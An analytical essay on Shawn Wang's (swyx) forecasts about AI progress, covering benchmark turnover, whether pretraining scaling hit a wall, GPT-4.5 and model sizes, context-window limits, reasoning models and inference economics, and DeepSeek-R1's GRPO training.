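# Shawn Wang on Scaling, Reasoning Models and the Pace of AI Progress

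## Who Shawn Wang is and how the Latent Space recaps judge progress

Shawn Wang, who posts online as swyx, is a writer, podcaster and conference organiser whose audience is software engineers. Wang's 2023 essay "The Rise of the AI Engineer" gave a name to programmers who build products on existing AI models rather than train new ones. In Latent Space's *Latent.Space 2024 Year in Review* (2024), Wang recalled working on the idea for about two months and deliberately leaving the term loosely defined, since most definitions that catch on are loose. By then the research firm Gartner had placed AI engineering at the top of its "hype curve", just before the curve's steep drop, and Wang took the placement as a sign of victory.

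Wang publishes most of his judgements through Latent Space, which began as a newsletter in 2022 and added a podcast in 2023. Alessio Fanelli of the venture capital firm Decibel Partners was the podcast's founding co-host. Vibhu Sapra now co-hosts, and Wang is founder and chief executive. Latent Space's near-daily newsletter, AINews, opens with a short commentary and then summarises what other people have posted. Wang also organises the AI Engineer conferences, whose organisers expect 3,000 engineers in London in February 2027 and hope for more than 7,000 in San Francisco that summer.

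Some time after the 2024 review, Wang joined Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin. An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a code editor, a terminal or a browser. In *Cognition*, an essay about the move, Wang argued that AI able to do software work would arrive in a fifth of the time that general AI needs and would capture four fifths of the value. Investors have since bet heavily on a similar idea. Cognition raised more than $1 billion in May 2026 at a $26 billion valuation, according to the newsletter Turing Post.

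So Wang's readership, ticket sales and employer all benefit if AI engineering grows. In the 2024 review, Fanelli called the podcast's growth chart a proxy for the whole industry. Latent Space also covers Cognition. Its *Sitemap* (2026) lists an AINews issue on the May funding round and an episode with guest Walden Yan of Cognition.

Wang's interest matters more on some subjects than others. AI engineers build on whatever models exist, so a halt to ever-larger models would not obviously hurt them, but a failure of coding agents would hurt Wang a good deal. Wang's optimism about agents therefore warrants more skepticism than a view on model size, and still more since the move to Cognition.

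### The recaps

Latent Space reviews the field at irregular intervals and in several forms, which differ in how directly they record Wang's own opinion.

- In late 2023 the recaps were monthly essays. Latent Space's *Sitemap* (2023) lists those for October and November. The December essay sorted the news into "four wars": over training data, between firms rich and poor in GPUs (the chips that train and run models), between all-purpose models and specialists in images or sound, and over the tools for building with models. The podcast edition, Latent Space's *The Four Wars of the AI Stack (Dec 2023 Audio Recap)* (2024), was the first recap in audio.
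- Latent Space's *The Winds of AI Winter* (2024) is a conversation between Wang and Fanelli, recorded in Singapore to accompany an essay, about the second quarter of 2024. It reuses the four wars.
- The 2024 year-end review is the podcast's hundredth episode, again a conversation, and runs to nearly two hours.
- For 2025 the nearest counterpart is an AINews issue of 25 February 2026, Latent Space's *WTF Happened in December 2025?* (2026). It has a few paragraphs of editorial comment, written as "we", above a very long digest of other people's posts.
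- Latent Space's *AIE Europe Debrief + Agent Labs Thesis* (2026) is a joint episode with the podcast Unsupervised Learning, made to go over what had changed in the year since the two shows' first joint episode.

The conversations are the best evidence of what Wang thinks, because the speaker labels distinguish Wang's words from Fanelli's. AINews digests are poor evidence because the opinions in them belong to the people who posted them, and Wang said in mid-2024 that Claude, Anthropic's model, produced most of the summaries.

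The podcast transcripts are machine-generated and contain errors. In the 2024 review, the coding test SWE-bench appears as "SweetBench" and "SuiteBench", and the knowledge test MMLU-Pro as "MMORPG Pro". Where Wang complains that people call anyone who praises Devin a shill, the transcript has "a Devon show". Some speaker labels are also wrong. At one point "swyx" both asks when computer vision will count as mature and answers the question. Wang says in the same episode that software for identifying who is speaking is "still way too hard to do properly". Surprising numbers and odd phrases in these transcripts need checking against the audio before anyone attributes them to Wang.

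### Four terms the recaps take for granted

Pretraining is the first and largest stage in training a language model. A developer collects a very large amount of text, splits it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and has the model predict each token from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the right tokens slightly more likely. After trillions of tokens, the model has learned grammar, many facts and some ability to solve problems. Shorter stages then turn it into an assistant.

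A scaling law is a measured regularity that relates a model's performance to its size, its data or the computation spent on it. The best-known example comes from DeepMind's "Chinchilla" paper of 2022:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here *L* is the model's error in predicting text, *N* its number of parameters, *D* the number of training tokens, and *E* the error that no amount of scale removes. *A* and *B* are constants. DeepMind estimated α at about 0.34 and β at about 0.28. With those values, halving the part of the error that comes from limited data takes roughly twelve times as much data. The gains are predictable, but each further halving requires another twelvefold increase.

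Inference-time compute, also called test-time compute, is the computation a model uses while producing an answer. A model can use more of it by writing a longer chain of intermediate steps, or by making many attempts from which a checker picks the best. Wang prefers "inference-time" because he thinks "test-time" suggests that people run models only to test them. The review also notes that the Chinchilla recipe finds the best use of a training budget but ignores the computation needed to run the model afterwards. Training takes about 6*ND* arithmetic operations, and generating each token takes about 2*N*. A company that expects to serve a great many tokens therefore does better with a smaller model, trained on more text, than Chinchilla recommends.

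Developers train a reasoning model, largely by reinforcement learning, to work through a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. They give it problems with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics and code, let it try each one repeatedly, and reinforce the chains that end in a correct result. Raschka (2025), in *The State Of LLMs 2025*, expected this method to spread to other domains. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was the first widely available reasoning model.

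### The same month a year earlier

Near the end of the 2024 review, Wang suggests that anyone who feels little is happening in AI should think back to the same time last year and count what has changed. One example in the episode is the ratings on LMSYS, a site where people vote between two models' answers. The votes yield an Elo score, which is higher the more often a model wins. Wang put the top score of 2023 at about 1200 and said that every leading lab now stood at 1275 or above. By the standard Elo formula, a 75-point gap means that voters would prefer the weakest of the December 2024 leaders to the best model of 2023 about 61% of the time. This is a real improvement, but a smaller one than the talk of the time might suggest.

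Wang's other example is OpenAI's falling share of production traffic. Slides that drew on data from Ramp, a corporate card issuer, showed OpenAI with about 95% in December 2023. Wang put its share a year later between 50% and 75%. Fanelli wondered how Ramp could tell from card spending which model a customer had used. Even if the figures are right, they measure competition rather than technical progress, because rivals can take customers from OpenAI in a year when the best model hardly improves.

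The habit is useful because it counters how quickly people get used to new models, and because it can reveal disappointing progress. State space models, an alternative to the transformer design behind nearly all large language models, failed Wang's test outright in 2024 because, a year on, Wang said, people were "still saying the exact same things".

The AINews issue of February 2026 is looser, presenting December 2025 as the month when coding changed permanently, after Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had released new models in quick succession. To support this claim, Latent Space built a website, which Conffab's *WTF Happened in 2025?* (2026) describes as a collection of moments showing how the shift unfolded. Latent Space concedes that the data are sparse and that it is hard to fit an S-shaped curve while living through it. A larger problem is that people who collect examples of a turning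 point will find them. Checking the same few measures every December is duller but less likely to mislead.

### Which benchmarks the labs report

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. It stops being useful once the best models get nearly everything right. In mid-2024 Wang said that leading models had reached 92% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of general knowledge. A rise to 95% or 97% would only show that they were memorising the test, because some of its questions are faulty.

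In the 2024 review, Wang turned this into a rule of thumb: labs behind the frontier keep measuring themselves on last year's benchmarks, while the leaders "tell you about benchmarks you've never heard of". At the end of 2023 people still talked about MMLU and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A year later OpenAI was presenting different tests, and attention had moved to SWE-bench, LiveBench, MMLU-Pro and the AIME mathematics competition. GPQA, a set of science questions written so that a search engine would not help, became outdated especially fast. Noam Brown of OpenAI pronounced it dead at the NeurIPS research conference in December 2024.

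Wang drew a second lesson from benchmarks that had become too easy. People who wanted to show that open-weight models (those whose trained parameters anyone may download) were catching up with closed ones often plotted both on a benchmark where scores were nearing 100. The lines had to converge because the leading models' scores had little room to rise. Wang thought the gap was widening at the time because of o1.

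The turnover has continued much as Wang described. In February 2026 Latent Space released "The End of SWE-Bench Verified", an episode with two OpenAI researchers. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in July, the results Latent Space (2026) quoted came from Terminal-Bench 2.1 and DeepSWE, neither of which was on Wang's list nineteen months earlier.

The rule is an easy and probably sound way to spot a lab that has fallen behind, but it is much less useful for judging the leaders. A lab may cite an unfamiliar test because it has outgrown the old ones or because it happens to do well on the new one, and a new test has no past scores for comparison. Wang was aware of the general problem and, in the same review, credited Scale, a data company, with one of the few credible leaderboards that keep their questions private so that nobody can train on them.

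### Mature, emerging, frontier and niche

Wang's third method sets scores aside and asks what people can rely on. The 2024 review sorts capabilities as follows.

| Group | What puts a capability there | Wang's examples, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Mature | Engineers can rely on it in production | General knowledge, long inputs (128,000 tokens), transcription of recordings, retrieval of documents, single-line code completion |
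| Emerging | It works, but not well enough for everyone to depend on | Tool use, understanding images, reading PDFs, live transcription, code generation across several files |
| Frontier | It impresses in a demonstration but has no settled daily use | Long inference, live voice conversation that the user can interrupt, models that run on the user's own device |
| Niche | It has devoted users and a narrow market | Base models (pretrained only, with no assistant training), state space models |

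Wang sorted the entries in the table by whether people were using them. His example was computer use, in which a model operates a screen with mouse and keyboard. Anthropic's demonstration was among the most popular of the year on the forum Hacker News, but Wang saw few people using the feature, which was too imprecise, too slow or too expensive, so he classed it as emerging. Judging by use is a sensible corrective to launch-day excitement, but Wang relied on what he saw among engineers around San Francisco, not on a survey. The frontier and niche groups also had less scrutiny than the rest, because about fifteen minutes of the recording were lost and Wang re-recorded that part alone on 31 December, when Fanelli was not there to object.

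Long inference has moved furthest, rising two groups to the top in about twelve months. Wang had put it at the frontier because nobody had yet worked out its daily use or how it would make "the large amount of money". It then became ordinary, and the software developer Simon Willison found in a review of 2025 that every notable lab had released a reasoning model.

Live voice has also moved, but less decisively. In spring 2026 AINews reported new voice models from OpenAI, which developers can rent and build into their own products, and one from Thinking Machines that works without the usual separate component for detecting when a person is speaking. In both headlines, AINews announced a new state of the art. That wording suits a technology that sells and is still improving quickly, so "emerging" fits live voice better than "mature".

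Results are mixed for models that run on the user's own device. In December 2024 Wang was thinking of things like Apple's notification summaries and the small Gemini model in the Chrome browser. In February 2026 Latent Space relayed one user's account of running Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on a single gaming graphics card, where it took ten minutes to finish a coding test that had typically taken five hours before AI. Another user, running a compressed version on different hardware, could not get the same model to edit a plain text file reliably. The first user's setup also took 22 gigabytes of graphics memory, far more than a phone has.

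The niche group has held up least well. Another model in the same Qwen family combines standard transformer layers with Gated Delta Networks, a recurrent design closely related to state space models, to process long inputs faster. Wang saw no progress in this alternative to transformers in 2024, but fourteen months later it was part of a mainstream model.

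## Whether scaling up pretraining has hit a limit

In December 2024, Wang thought that language models had more or less stopped getting bigger, and argued this in about ninety seconds of Latent Space's 2024 review. Wang said that the labs had scaled up from 2020 to 2023, from GPT-3's 175 billion parameters to roughly 1.8 trillion in GPT-4, and then hit what Wang called a wall at about 2 trillion. (OpenAI published the GPT-3 figure, but the GPT-4 figure comes from leaks that OpenAI has not confirmed.) The evidence was mainly that expected models had not been released. "As far as everyone is concerned", Wang said, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Opus was not coming out, GPT-4.5 was not coming out, and Google had yet to release a Pro version of Gemini 2.

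Nobody thought 10 trillion was a good idea, according to Wang, given the cost of training, the amount of data and the cost of running the result. DeepMind's Chinchilla recipe makes the first two worries concrete. It calls for about 20 training tokens per parameter, so the training computation *C* grows with the square of the model's size:

$$C \approx 6ND \approx 6N(20N) = 120N^2$$

A 2-trillion-parameter model would need 40 trillion tokens and about 4.8 × 10²⁶ operations. A 10-trillion-parameter model would need 200 trillion tokens and 1.2 × 10²⁸ operations, which is five times the text and twenty-five times the computation. These figures apply to a dense model, which uses all its parameters on every token. A mixture-of-experts model uses only a fraction of them for each token, so it costs less to train and run than its total size suggests. Wang counted total parameters, which a lab can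 increase without a proportional increase in costs.

The running cost mattered because customers would have to pay it. Wang doubted that anyone would pay ten times the price of GPT-4. He thought people wanted something more useful instead, which was why labs were turning to inference-time compute.

Wang also suspected that money was short. OpenAI was rumored to have wanted more than the $6.6 billion it raised in 2024. A lab has to pay for a bigger pretrained model up front, but it can bill customers for inference as they use it. Wang found it interesting that the new method had arrived just as funding for pretraining was "kind of" drying up. Any shortage was brief, since OpenAI announced a $40 billion round in March 2025.

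None of this amounted to an AI winter like those of the 1970s and 1980s, when funding and interest collapsed. Wang had looked for signs of one in mid-2024, but by December he thought they had disappeared. Fanelli said the winter had only ever been "in the vibes", but that a real one would follow if agents didn't start working in 2025.

Wang expected the richest labs to keep buying chips regardless. For them, buying had become "an article of faith", even though start-ups that planned to raise $60 million and spend $50 million of it on Nvidia chips had vanished. A lab that no longer knows exactly what to scale also needs general-purpose computing power for experiments, and its customers keep using more of its existing models. This part of his forecast has held up very well.

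### The NeurIPS debate and what Sutskever saw

That same month, Latent Space held a debate on the question alongside NeurIPS. Dylan Patel, who founded the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, readily agreed to argue for scaling. Wang then needed someone willing to say in public that scaling had hit a wall, and by implication that OpenAI's Sam Altman was wrong. Jonathan Frankle, chief AI scientist at Databricks, took that side and, by Wang's account, won.

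Wang also said that Frankle did not believe the position he argued. Wang had told him to play a character, and Frankle "still believes that we can scale more". The result reflects Frankle's debating and the mood of the room, so it is very weak evidence about scaling. Fanelli recalled that Patel named a score of 80% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench by the end of 2025 as a sign that models were still improving. The best systems were then at about 50%. Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 on the benchmark's Verified version in November 2025. Patel was right about progress, but the score does not show how much of it came from pretraining.

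Wang gave more weight to three conference speakers: Sepp Hochreiter, who created the LSTM (an older kind of language network) with Jürgen Schmidhuber; Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI; and Noam Brown, who works on reasoning models there. Wang took all three, along with Frankle, to be saying in different ways that scaling large pretrained models had reached some kind of limit and that the field needed something new.

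Fanelli heard Sutskever a little differently, as saying that chips and computation were still growing but data was not growing at the same rate, so the method that had brought the field this far would not take it the rest of the way. That is a weaker claim than Wang's and easier to defend. All three speakers also had a stake in the idea that pretraining had hit a limit. Hochreiter had a new version of the LSTM, Sutskever had raised a billion dollars for a company with its own approach, and Brown had o1. They may well have chosen those projects because they already believed pretraining had hit a limit.

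The idea that pretraining had hit a limit was also less new to the field than Shawn Wang suggested when he said that people arrived at NeurIPS believing in more scale. Newcomer's *Our Biggest Takeaways from Cerebral Valley* reports that Alexandr Wang of Scale AI had already told about 350 founders and investors that pretraining had "genuinely hit a wall".

Shawn Wang gave Sutskever's opinion particular weight because of the history in Latent Space's *What Ilya Saw*, an essay Wang wrote in an afternoon around the time of the conference. The title plays on a question people asked after OpenAI's board, with Sutskever on it, briefly removed Altman in November 2023. The subtitle lists the years 2014, 2016, 2024 and 2023. The evidence for 2016 comes from old emails that OpenAI published in its legal fight with Elon Musk. In them, Sutskever explained what he was seeing and why the company had to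 scale up its GPUs, while OpenAI was, as Wang put it, still playing the video game Dota. Wang called this prescient and admitted to having seen no path from Dota to today's models.

The emails also included Sutskever's view that one big training run was worth much more than a hundred small ones using the same total resources. Wang compared this with an account by David Luan, a former OpenAI executive, of how Google's researchers had divided their computing power through an internal marketplace.

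Wang understandably took notice when Sutskever, one of the earliest believers in scale, said that the data was running out. But Sutskever's foresight in 2016 was about whether scaling would work at all. Predicting when it will stop is a different skill, which nobody had yet had a chance to demonstrate.

### The case against a wall

Patel's side of the argument appeared in print the same week. In *Scaling Laws*, Patel, Nishball and colleagues (2024) dismissed talk of a wall as "FUD" (fear, uncertainty and doubt) and accused commentators of looking at one trend and missing the rest. They compared pretraining to processor clock speeds, which stopped rising in the 2000s. Computing kept improving because manufacturers put several cores on each chip, so anyone who judged progress by clock speed alone would have wrongly concluded that it had ended. In the same way, they argued, pretraining would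 become one of several sources of improvement, alongside synthetic data, reinforcement learning and inference-time compute, and their gains would add up.

Patel and colleagues conceded that the best text, such as textbooks and documentation, was used up and that web data was not growing as fast as computing power. The trillion-parameter models of the day had therefore trained on less text than is optimal under the Chinchilla scaling law. A model that is too large for its data tends to memorise instead of generalising. But they thought labs could get round the shortage. They estimated that Meta had about 100 times as much data as the public internet, if it could lawfully use it, and people uploaded 720,000 hours of video to YouTube every day. Labs could also generate text with one model, filter it with another and train on what remained.

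They relied heavily on companies' spending as evidence. Amazon was preparing 400,000 of its own chips for Anthropic, costing about $6.5 billion, and Meta planned a two-gigawatt data centre in Louisiana. But Wang, who thought scaling up pretraining had hit a limit, predicted the same spending and gave other reasons for it. The spending is therefore consistent with both views and isn't evidence for one over the other.

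The two accounts differ most over Claude 3.5 Opus. Wang counted its absence as a sign that bigger models had stopped paying off. According to Patel and colleagues, Anthropic had finished training it, and it had improved as much as its size predicted. They said Anthropic then used it internally to write training data and score answers for the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which got much better and cost about the same to run, leaving little reason to sell the more expensive model. They cited no source for this, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in January 2025 that no larger or more expensive model had been involved in training 3.5 Sonnet. The example is therefore doubtful, but the general point is good, because a company can train a larger model successfully and choose not to sell it. The weak step in Wang's argument is the assumption that a model that isn't for sale hasn't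 been trained.

Other observers took positions between these two. Willison (2024), summarising an essay by Arvind Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor and Benedikt Ströbl, noted that no big lab had made a convincing leap in the two years since GPT-4. Days later Willison quoted Jack Clark of Anthropic, who granted that, in a narrow sense, larger models were gaining less on hard benchmarks than their predecessors had. But Clark thought scaling in the broader sense had not hit a wall, because labs could now also scale the computation a model used after training.

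### GPT-4.5 and the larger models that followed

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025, about ten weeks after Wang said it was not coming out. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Pro the same month. Anthropic never released Claude 3.5 Opus, the third missing product on Wang's list.

OpenAI described GPT-4.5 as its largest model yet and did not give a parameter count. Altman warned that it was "a giant, expensive model" and would not crush benchmarks. By OpenAI's own figures, it beat GPT-4o, the company's standard model, by 71% to 54% on the GPQA science questions and by 37% to 9% on the AIME mathematics competition. More pretraining had clearly helped, but o3-mini, a small reasoning model, scored 80% and 87% on the same two tests at a tiny fraction of the price.

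GPT-4.5 cost developers $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, thirty and fifteen times GPT-4o's prices. In April 2025 OpenAI told developers it would withdraw the model from its API, which it did in July. Wang was wrong about the release but mostly right about the market. He had imagined a tenfold increase over GPT-4, which launched at $30 and $60, but customers balked at a much smaller one.

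Model sizes since then are harder to establish because the leading labs rarely publish them. Musk, however, said in November 2025 that xAI had based Grok 3 and Grok 4 on a 3-trillion-parameter model. Grok 3 came out in February 2025, so if Musk's figure is right, xAI passed the 2-trillion wall within about two months of Wang's describing it. Nesov, in *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, estimated from outside the labs that Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 "probably" had multiple trillions of parameters.

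| Model | Total parameters | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | OpenAI published it |
| GPT-4 (2023) | About 1.8 trillion | Leaks; OpenAI has not disclosed it |
| Grok 3 and 4 (2025) | 3 trillion | Musk's remark |
| GPT-4.5 (2025) | Unknown | OpenAI has not disclosed it |
| Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) | Multiple trillions | Nesov's estimate; Google and Anthropic have not disclosed it |
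| GLM-5 (2026) | 744 billion | Open weights, which anyone can count |
| Unnamed models (spring 2026) | More than 10 trillion | Wang's remark; no lab has disclosed it |

The last row comes from the joint episode with Unsupervised Learning, which Latent Space released on 23 April 2026. Wang and the host, Jacob Effron, had been talking about Claude Mythos, which Anthropic was then offering only to selected organisations. Wang spoke of "the dawn of like larger than 10 trillion parameter models". He did not give a source or tie the number to a particular model.

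Wang later retracted his claim that model size had hit a limit. He told Effron in the Latent Space transcript that the theory that models had capped out at 2 trillion was "proving to be wrong", perhaps by a factor of a hundred or more. His retraction softened the original claim a little. In April 2026 he described the cap as a theory he had been "considering" for a while, whereas in December 2024 he had said flatly that the labs were not going to 10 trillion.

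Wang had also come to think that a lab might train a giant model and not release it. He pointed out that Google announced Gemini in three sizes but sells only the smaller two, and he guessed, in what he called theorising, that Google was keeping the largest to train the others. He was wrong that Google had never released the largest size, since subscribers could use the first Gemini Ultra from February 2024, but no later Ultra model has followed. Wang now thought that any lab ought to keep its largest model and use it to train smaller ones, which is close to what Patel and colleagues had said about Claude 3.5 Opus.

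Wang expected the rationing of giant models to be temporary. Labs had much larger clusters on the way over the next three to five years, and he doubted that access to models with more than 10 trillion parameters would still be scarce in two years. Effron replied that the labs would then ration the next size up, and Wang agreed. Nesov was less hopeful about the hardware and expected Nvidia's systems to lag at serving models with tens of trillions of parameters until 2028 or 2029.

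Wang still doubts that scaling can continue without limit. In the same episode he said everyone could see that this method would not yield another thousandfold or millionfold increase, because that would eventually mean covering most of the planet in data centres. People like Sutskever were looking for a different scaling law. By then, Sutskever's own doubts had shifted from data to generalisation. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, he called language models' ability to generalise "inadequate" and suspected that reinforcement learning or poor data selection might be to blame.

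Practitioners went back to treating pretraining as ordinary work. In Latent Space's *How to land a job at a frontier lab (on Pretraining)* (2026), the AINews commentary for 18 May passed on career advice from Vlad Feinberg, the head of pretraining at Google DeepMind according to The Peterman Post's *Google DeepMind Pre-Training Lead*. Feinberg recommended learning to tune the low-level code that runs on the chips and, as an exercise, deriving Chinchilla laws for dense and mixture-of-experts models. Google's demand for such people does not settle how far scaling will go. The digest below the commentary had stronger evidence. In it, the coding company Cursor announced that it was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total computation.

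In August, Beren (2026) remarked in *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* that people now treat scaling laws as obvious and almost trivial. Beren agreed that bigger models trained with more computation get better, but wrote the note to explain why achieving this in practice is harder than it sounds.

### Context length and memory

Wang's scepticism about scale has since shifted to the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. He told Effron that it was the slowest thing to scale in language models. Going from 4,000 tokens to a million had taken perhaps three years, "and that's about it". Gemini had offered a million-token window for two years and, Wang said, no one was using it.

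Wang was describing a stall after a very fast start, a 250-fold increase in three years. Latent Space's *Context Drought*, the AINews issue of 13 March 2026, attributes the stall to a worldwide shortage of memory, especially the fast kind that manufacturers package beside an AI processor.

The reason long contexts need so much is that a standard transformer stores two sets of numbers, called keys and values, for every token it has read, in every layer. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, whose design is public, has 126 layers and keeps 8 sets of 128 keys and 128 values in each. At two bytes per number, that comes to

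$$2 \times 126 \times 8 \times 128 \times 2 \approx 516{,}000 \text{ bytes per token.}$$

A single conversation of a million tokens would then take about 516 gigabytes, not counting the model itself. That is more than six of Nvidia's 80-gigabyte H100 chips can hold. Meta built that model for 128,000 tokens, so the figure only illustrates the scale. Larger models also use more of the same memory. At one byte per parameter, the weights of a 10-trillion-parameter model take up 10 terabytes.

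Latent Space was willing to bet that context windows would not go meaningfully above a million tokens in the next two years, and that they would fall short of the hundredfold growth Altman had predicted. Wang went further in a conversation with the chip analyst Doug O'Laughlin, quoted in the issue, saying that a million might be the limit for five or ten years. O'Laughlin said "probably", but expected the market to find more supply eventually. He imagined free users getting a thousand tokens while a million became "like a mansion". Wang supplied the phrase "context rationing".

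The two-year bet is the more careful of the two forecasts, but it should define whether an advertised context length counts or only one that people use in practice. Meta had already advertised 10 million tokens for Llama 4 Scout in April 2025. The bet also assumes that longer contexts must take proportionally more memory, which several research groups are trying to change. AI Central's *The Memory Problem* describes work that Nvidia published in January 2026, two months before the bet, in which a model compresses what it reads into its weights. At two million tokens on one H100, that model ran 35 times faster than one with full attention.

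## Reasoning models, inference-time compute and their cost

In Latent Space's *2024 Year in Review* with Fanelli, Wang picked OpenAI's o1 as the biggest release of the year. By his account, OpenAI first demonstrated the model internally around November 2023 and had it in ChatGPT by September 2024, which he thought was very quick given that this included safety testing. Users got used to it immediately, complained about it and kept using Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

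Wang also said that anyone else could have built it first. OpenAI's plans had been an open secret since it hired Noam Brown, and Sutskever had tried the same idea without success in 2021, under the name GPT-Zero. In June 2025, Brown told Wang and Fanelli in Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations* that a model must already be fairly capable before extra thinking helps it, which is a likely reason for Sutskever's failure. Brown doubted that reasoning would have helped GPT-2, just as a pigeon would not improve at chess by thinking for a thousand years. The episode notes suggest that o1 needed GPT-4 and GPT-4o as a foundation, but describe this as untested. If so, only the few labs with a model near GPT-4's level could have built o1 first, and the new method depended on the large-scale pretraining that Wang thought had reached its limit.

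That episode's title uses "test time compute", the term Wang had rejected six months earlier. Wang had preferred "inference-time" partly because labs now considered the cost of running a model when deciding how to train it. Wang went from this point to o1 within a few sentences, but the two are separate matters.

### Longer answers and smaller models

A lab can choose a model's size before training with later use in mind, and it can let the model think longer when using it after training, but it can do either without the other. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, far more than the Chinchilla recipe calls for, so that a smaller model would be cheap to run, but Llama 3 was not a reasoning model.

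Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, worked out the choice of size. One of them was Jonathan Frankle, who argued in Wang's debate that scaling had hit a wall. They fix the quality a lab wants and look for the number of parameters *N* and training tokens *D* that reach it with the least total computation:

$$\text{total} = 6ND + 2ND_{\text{use}}$$

*D*<sub>use</sub> is the number of tokens, read and written, that the model will process for its users. Use takes more compute than training once 2*ND*<sub>use</sub> exceeds 6*ND*, which happens when the model, whatever its size, has processed three times as many tokens for users as it was trained on. For Llama 3, that is 45 trillion tokens, or 90 billion exchanges of 500 tokens each. If the model reasons at length and each exchange takes 10,000 tokens, it is only 4.5 billion exchanges. Longer reasoning therefore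 strengthens the case for a smaller model.

The paper's main example is a lab that wants the quality of a 13-billion-parameter Chinchilla model and expects 2 trillion tokens of use. Serving those tokens would take 5.2 × 10²² operations, about half the total. A 7-billion-parameter model would need 2.8 × 10²². The lab must train the smaller model on more text to match the larger one, which takes about 0.7 × 10²² extra operations, but it still saves 1.7 × 10²² operations, or 17%.

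Sardana and colleagues trained 47 small models, with up to 10,000 tokens per parameter, to check that such models keep learning from so much text. The models kept improving, but more slowly than a formula fitted to ordinary training runs predicts. The researchers ran their analysis in dollars as well as in operations, but both versions require a lab to guess its future demand before training. Wang said this different scaling law was something "we did not know last year", but Meta had already given cheap inference as a reason for the design of its first LLaMA models in early 2023.

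Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, put both decisions into one budget. They let a model make *k* attempts at a problem and count it as solved if any attempt is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of solving the problem is

$$1 - (1 - p)^k.$$

A model that is right 10% of the time has a 65% chance of solving a problem at least once in ten attempts. The compute needed for one attempt by a 70-billion-parameter model is enough for 70 attempts by a one-billion-parameter model. After fitting their formulas to 106 small models, Roberts and colleagues concluded that a lab that plans to sample repeatedly should train much smaller models on much more text than Chinchilla recommends.

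This only weakly supports Wang's instinct that the two ideas belong together. All the models had fewer than a billion parameters, the tasks were simple, and repeated attempts are useful only if something can pick out the right one. None of the models learned to write a long chain of reasoning like o1's. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also cautions that the gains from inference-time compute depend on the task and on how the system searches for answers and checks them.

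### Who pays for the thinking

Wang was at least as interested in the commercial side of o1 as in the technical side. Reasoning turns part of a lab's fixed training cost into a variable cost that customers pay per token, with a margin on top. Wang thought this made it much easier for a lab to control its profits. He also found it "very convenient" that no GPT-5 had appeared while money for larger training runs seemed to be in short supply.

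The argument works better for developers who pay by the token than for subscribers, who pay a fixed monthly fee however much compute the model uses. In January 2025 Altman said OpenAI was losing money on its $200-a-month plan because people used it more than expected. In the same conversation, Wang gave Google's Deep Research as a counterexample, saying it used "a ton of inference" and was free during its preview. Labs also pay for reinforcement learning up front.

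Labs have since moved in the direction Wang described. A May 2026 AINews headline in Latent Space's index reports that Anthropic had begun metering programmatic use of Claude, meaning use by software rather than by a person typing. Scarce capital can no longer be the reason, since another headline, from February 2026, reports OpenAI raising $110 billion.

By the spring of 2026, inference had become a large enough business for AINews to write an editorial about it, Latent Space's *The Inference Inflection*. It quotes Altman as saying that OpenAI has to become, to a significant degree, an inference company. It also points to a cost that Wang's 2024 argument left out. Agents use software that runs on ordinary processors (CPUs), not GPUs. Reinforcement learning also uses CPUs, to simulate the programs in which a model practises. The analyst Doug O'Laughlin told Wang that companies had put off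 replacing the CPUs they bought in 2020 and 2021 to spend more on GPUs, and that a shortage might follow.

The evidence for the size of the boom is weaker. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, multiplied a 10,000-fold rise in the computation each piece of work needs by a hundredfold rise in usage, and concluded that demand had grown a millionfold in two years. He described the figure as what he believed and felt, and Nvidia sells the chips. The editorial acknowledges that Intel's chief executive has an obvious interest in talking up demand for CPUs, but quotes Huang without a similar warning.

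### DeepSeek-R1 and the open–closed gap

Wang held two opinions about o1's lead that are hard to reconcile. He said that o1 had widened the gap between closed and open-weight models and that open models would probably not close it "for a while". Later in the same episode, he wondered whether o1 had much protection from imitation. Cosine, a coding-agent start-up, had fine-tuned GPT-4o to beat o1 on coding tasks, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had previewed its own reasoning model about ten weeks after o1's launch. Wang said the o1 team would reply that the work had taken two years, and he left the question open.

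Both can be true if the first is about the size of o1's lead and the second about how long it would last. Later events fit the second better. DeepSeek released the full R1 on 20 January 2025, about a month after Wang and Fanelli recorded most of the episode, and let anyone download it. DeepSeek reported that R1 scored 79.8% on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, against 79.2% for o1, and 71.5% on the hardest GPQA science questions, against 75.7% for o1. It charged $2.19 per million output tokens when OpenAI charged $60 for o1.

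The method was simple enough to explain the speed. Lecture slides from Stanford CS224R (2026), a course on reinforcement learning, describe how DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the experimental version that came before R1. For each question the model writes 16 answers. The algorithm, called GRPO, gives each answer a reward *r*, such as 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and compares it with the rest of its group:

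$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If 4 of the 16 answers are correct, each correct one scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the tokens in the correct answers more likely and those in the wrong ones less likely. The slides show accuracy and answer length rising together during training. For this, DeepSeek needed a strong base model and many questions with checkable answers. It did not need to see o1's chain of thought, so hiding it gave OpenAI little protection.

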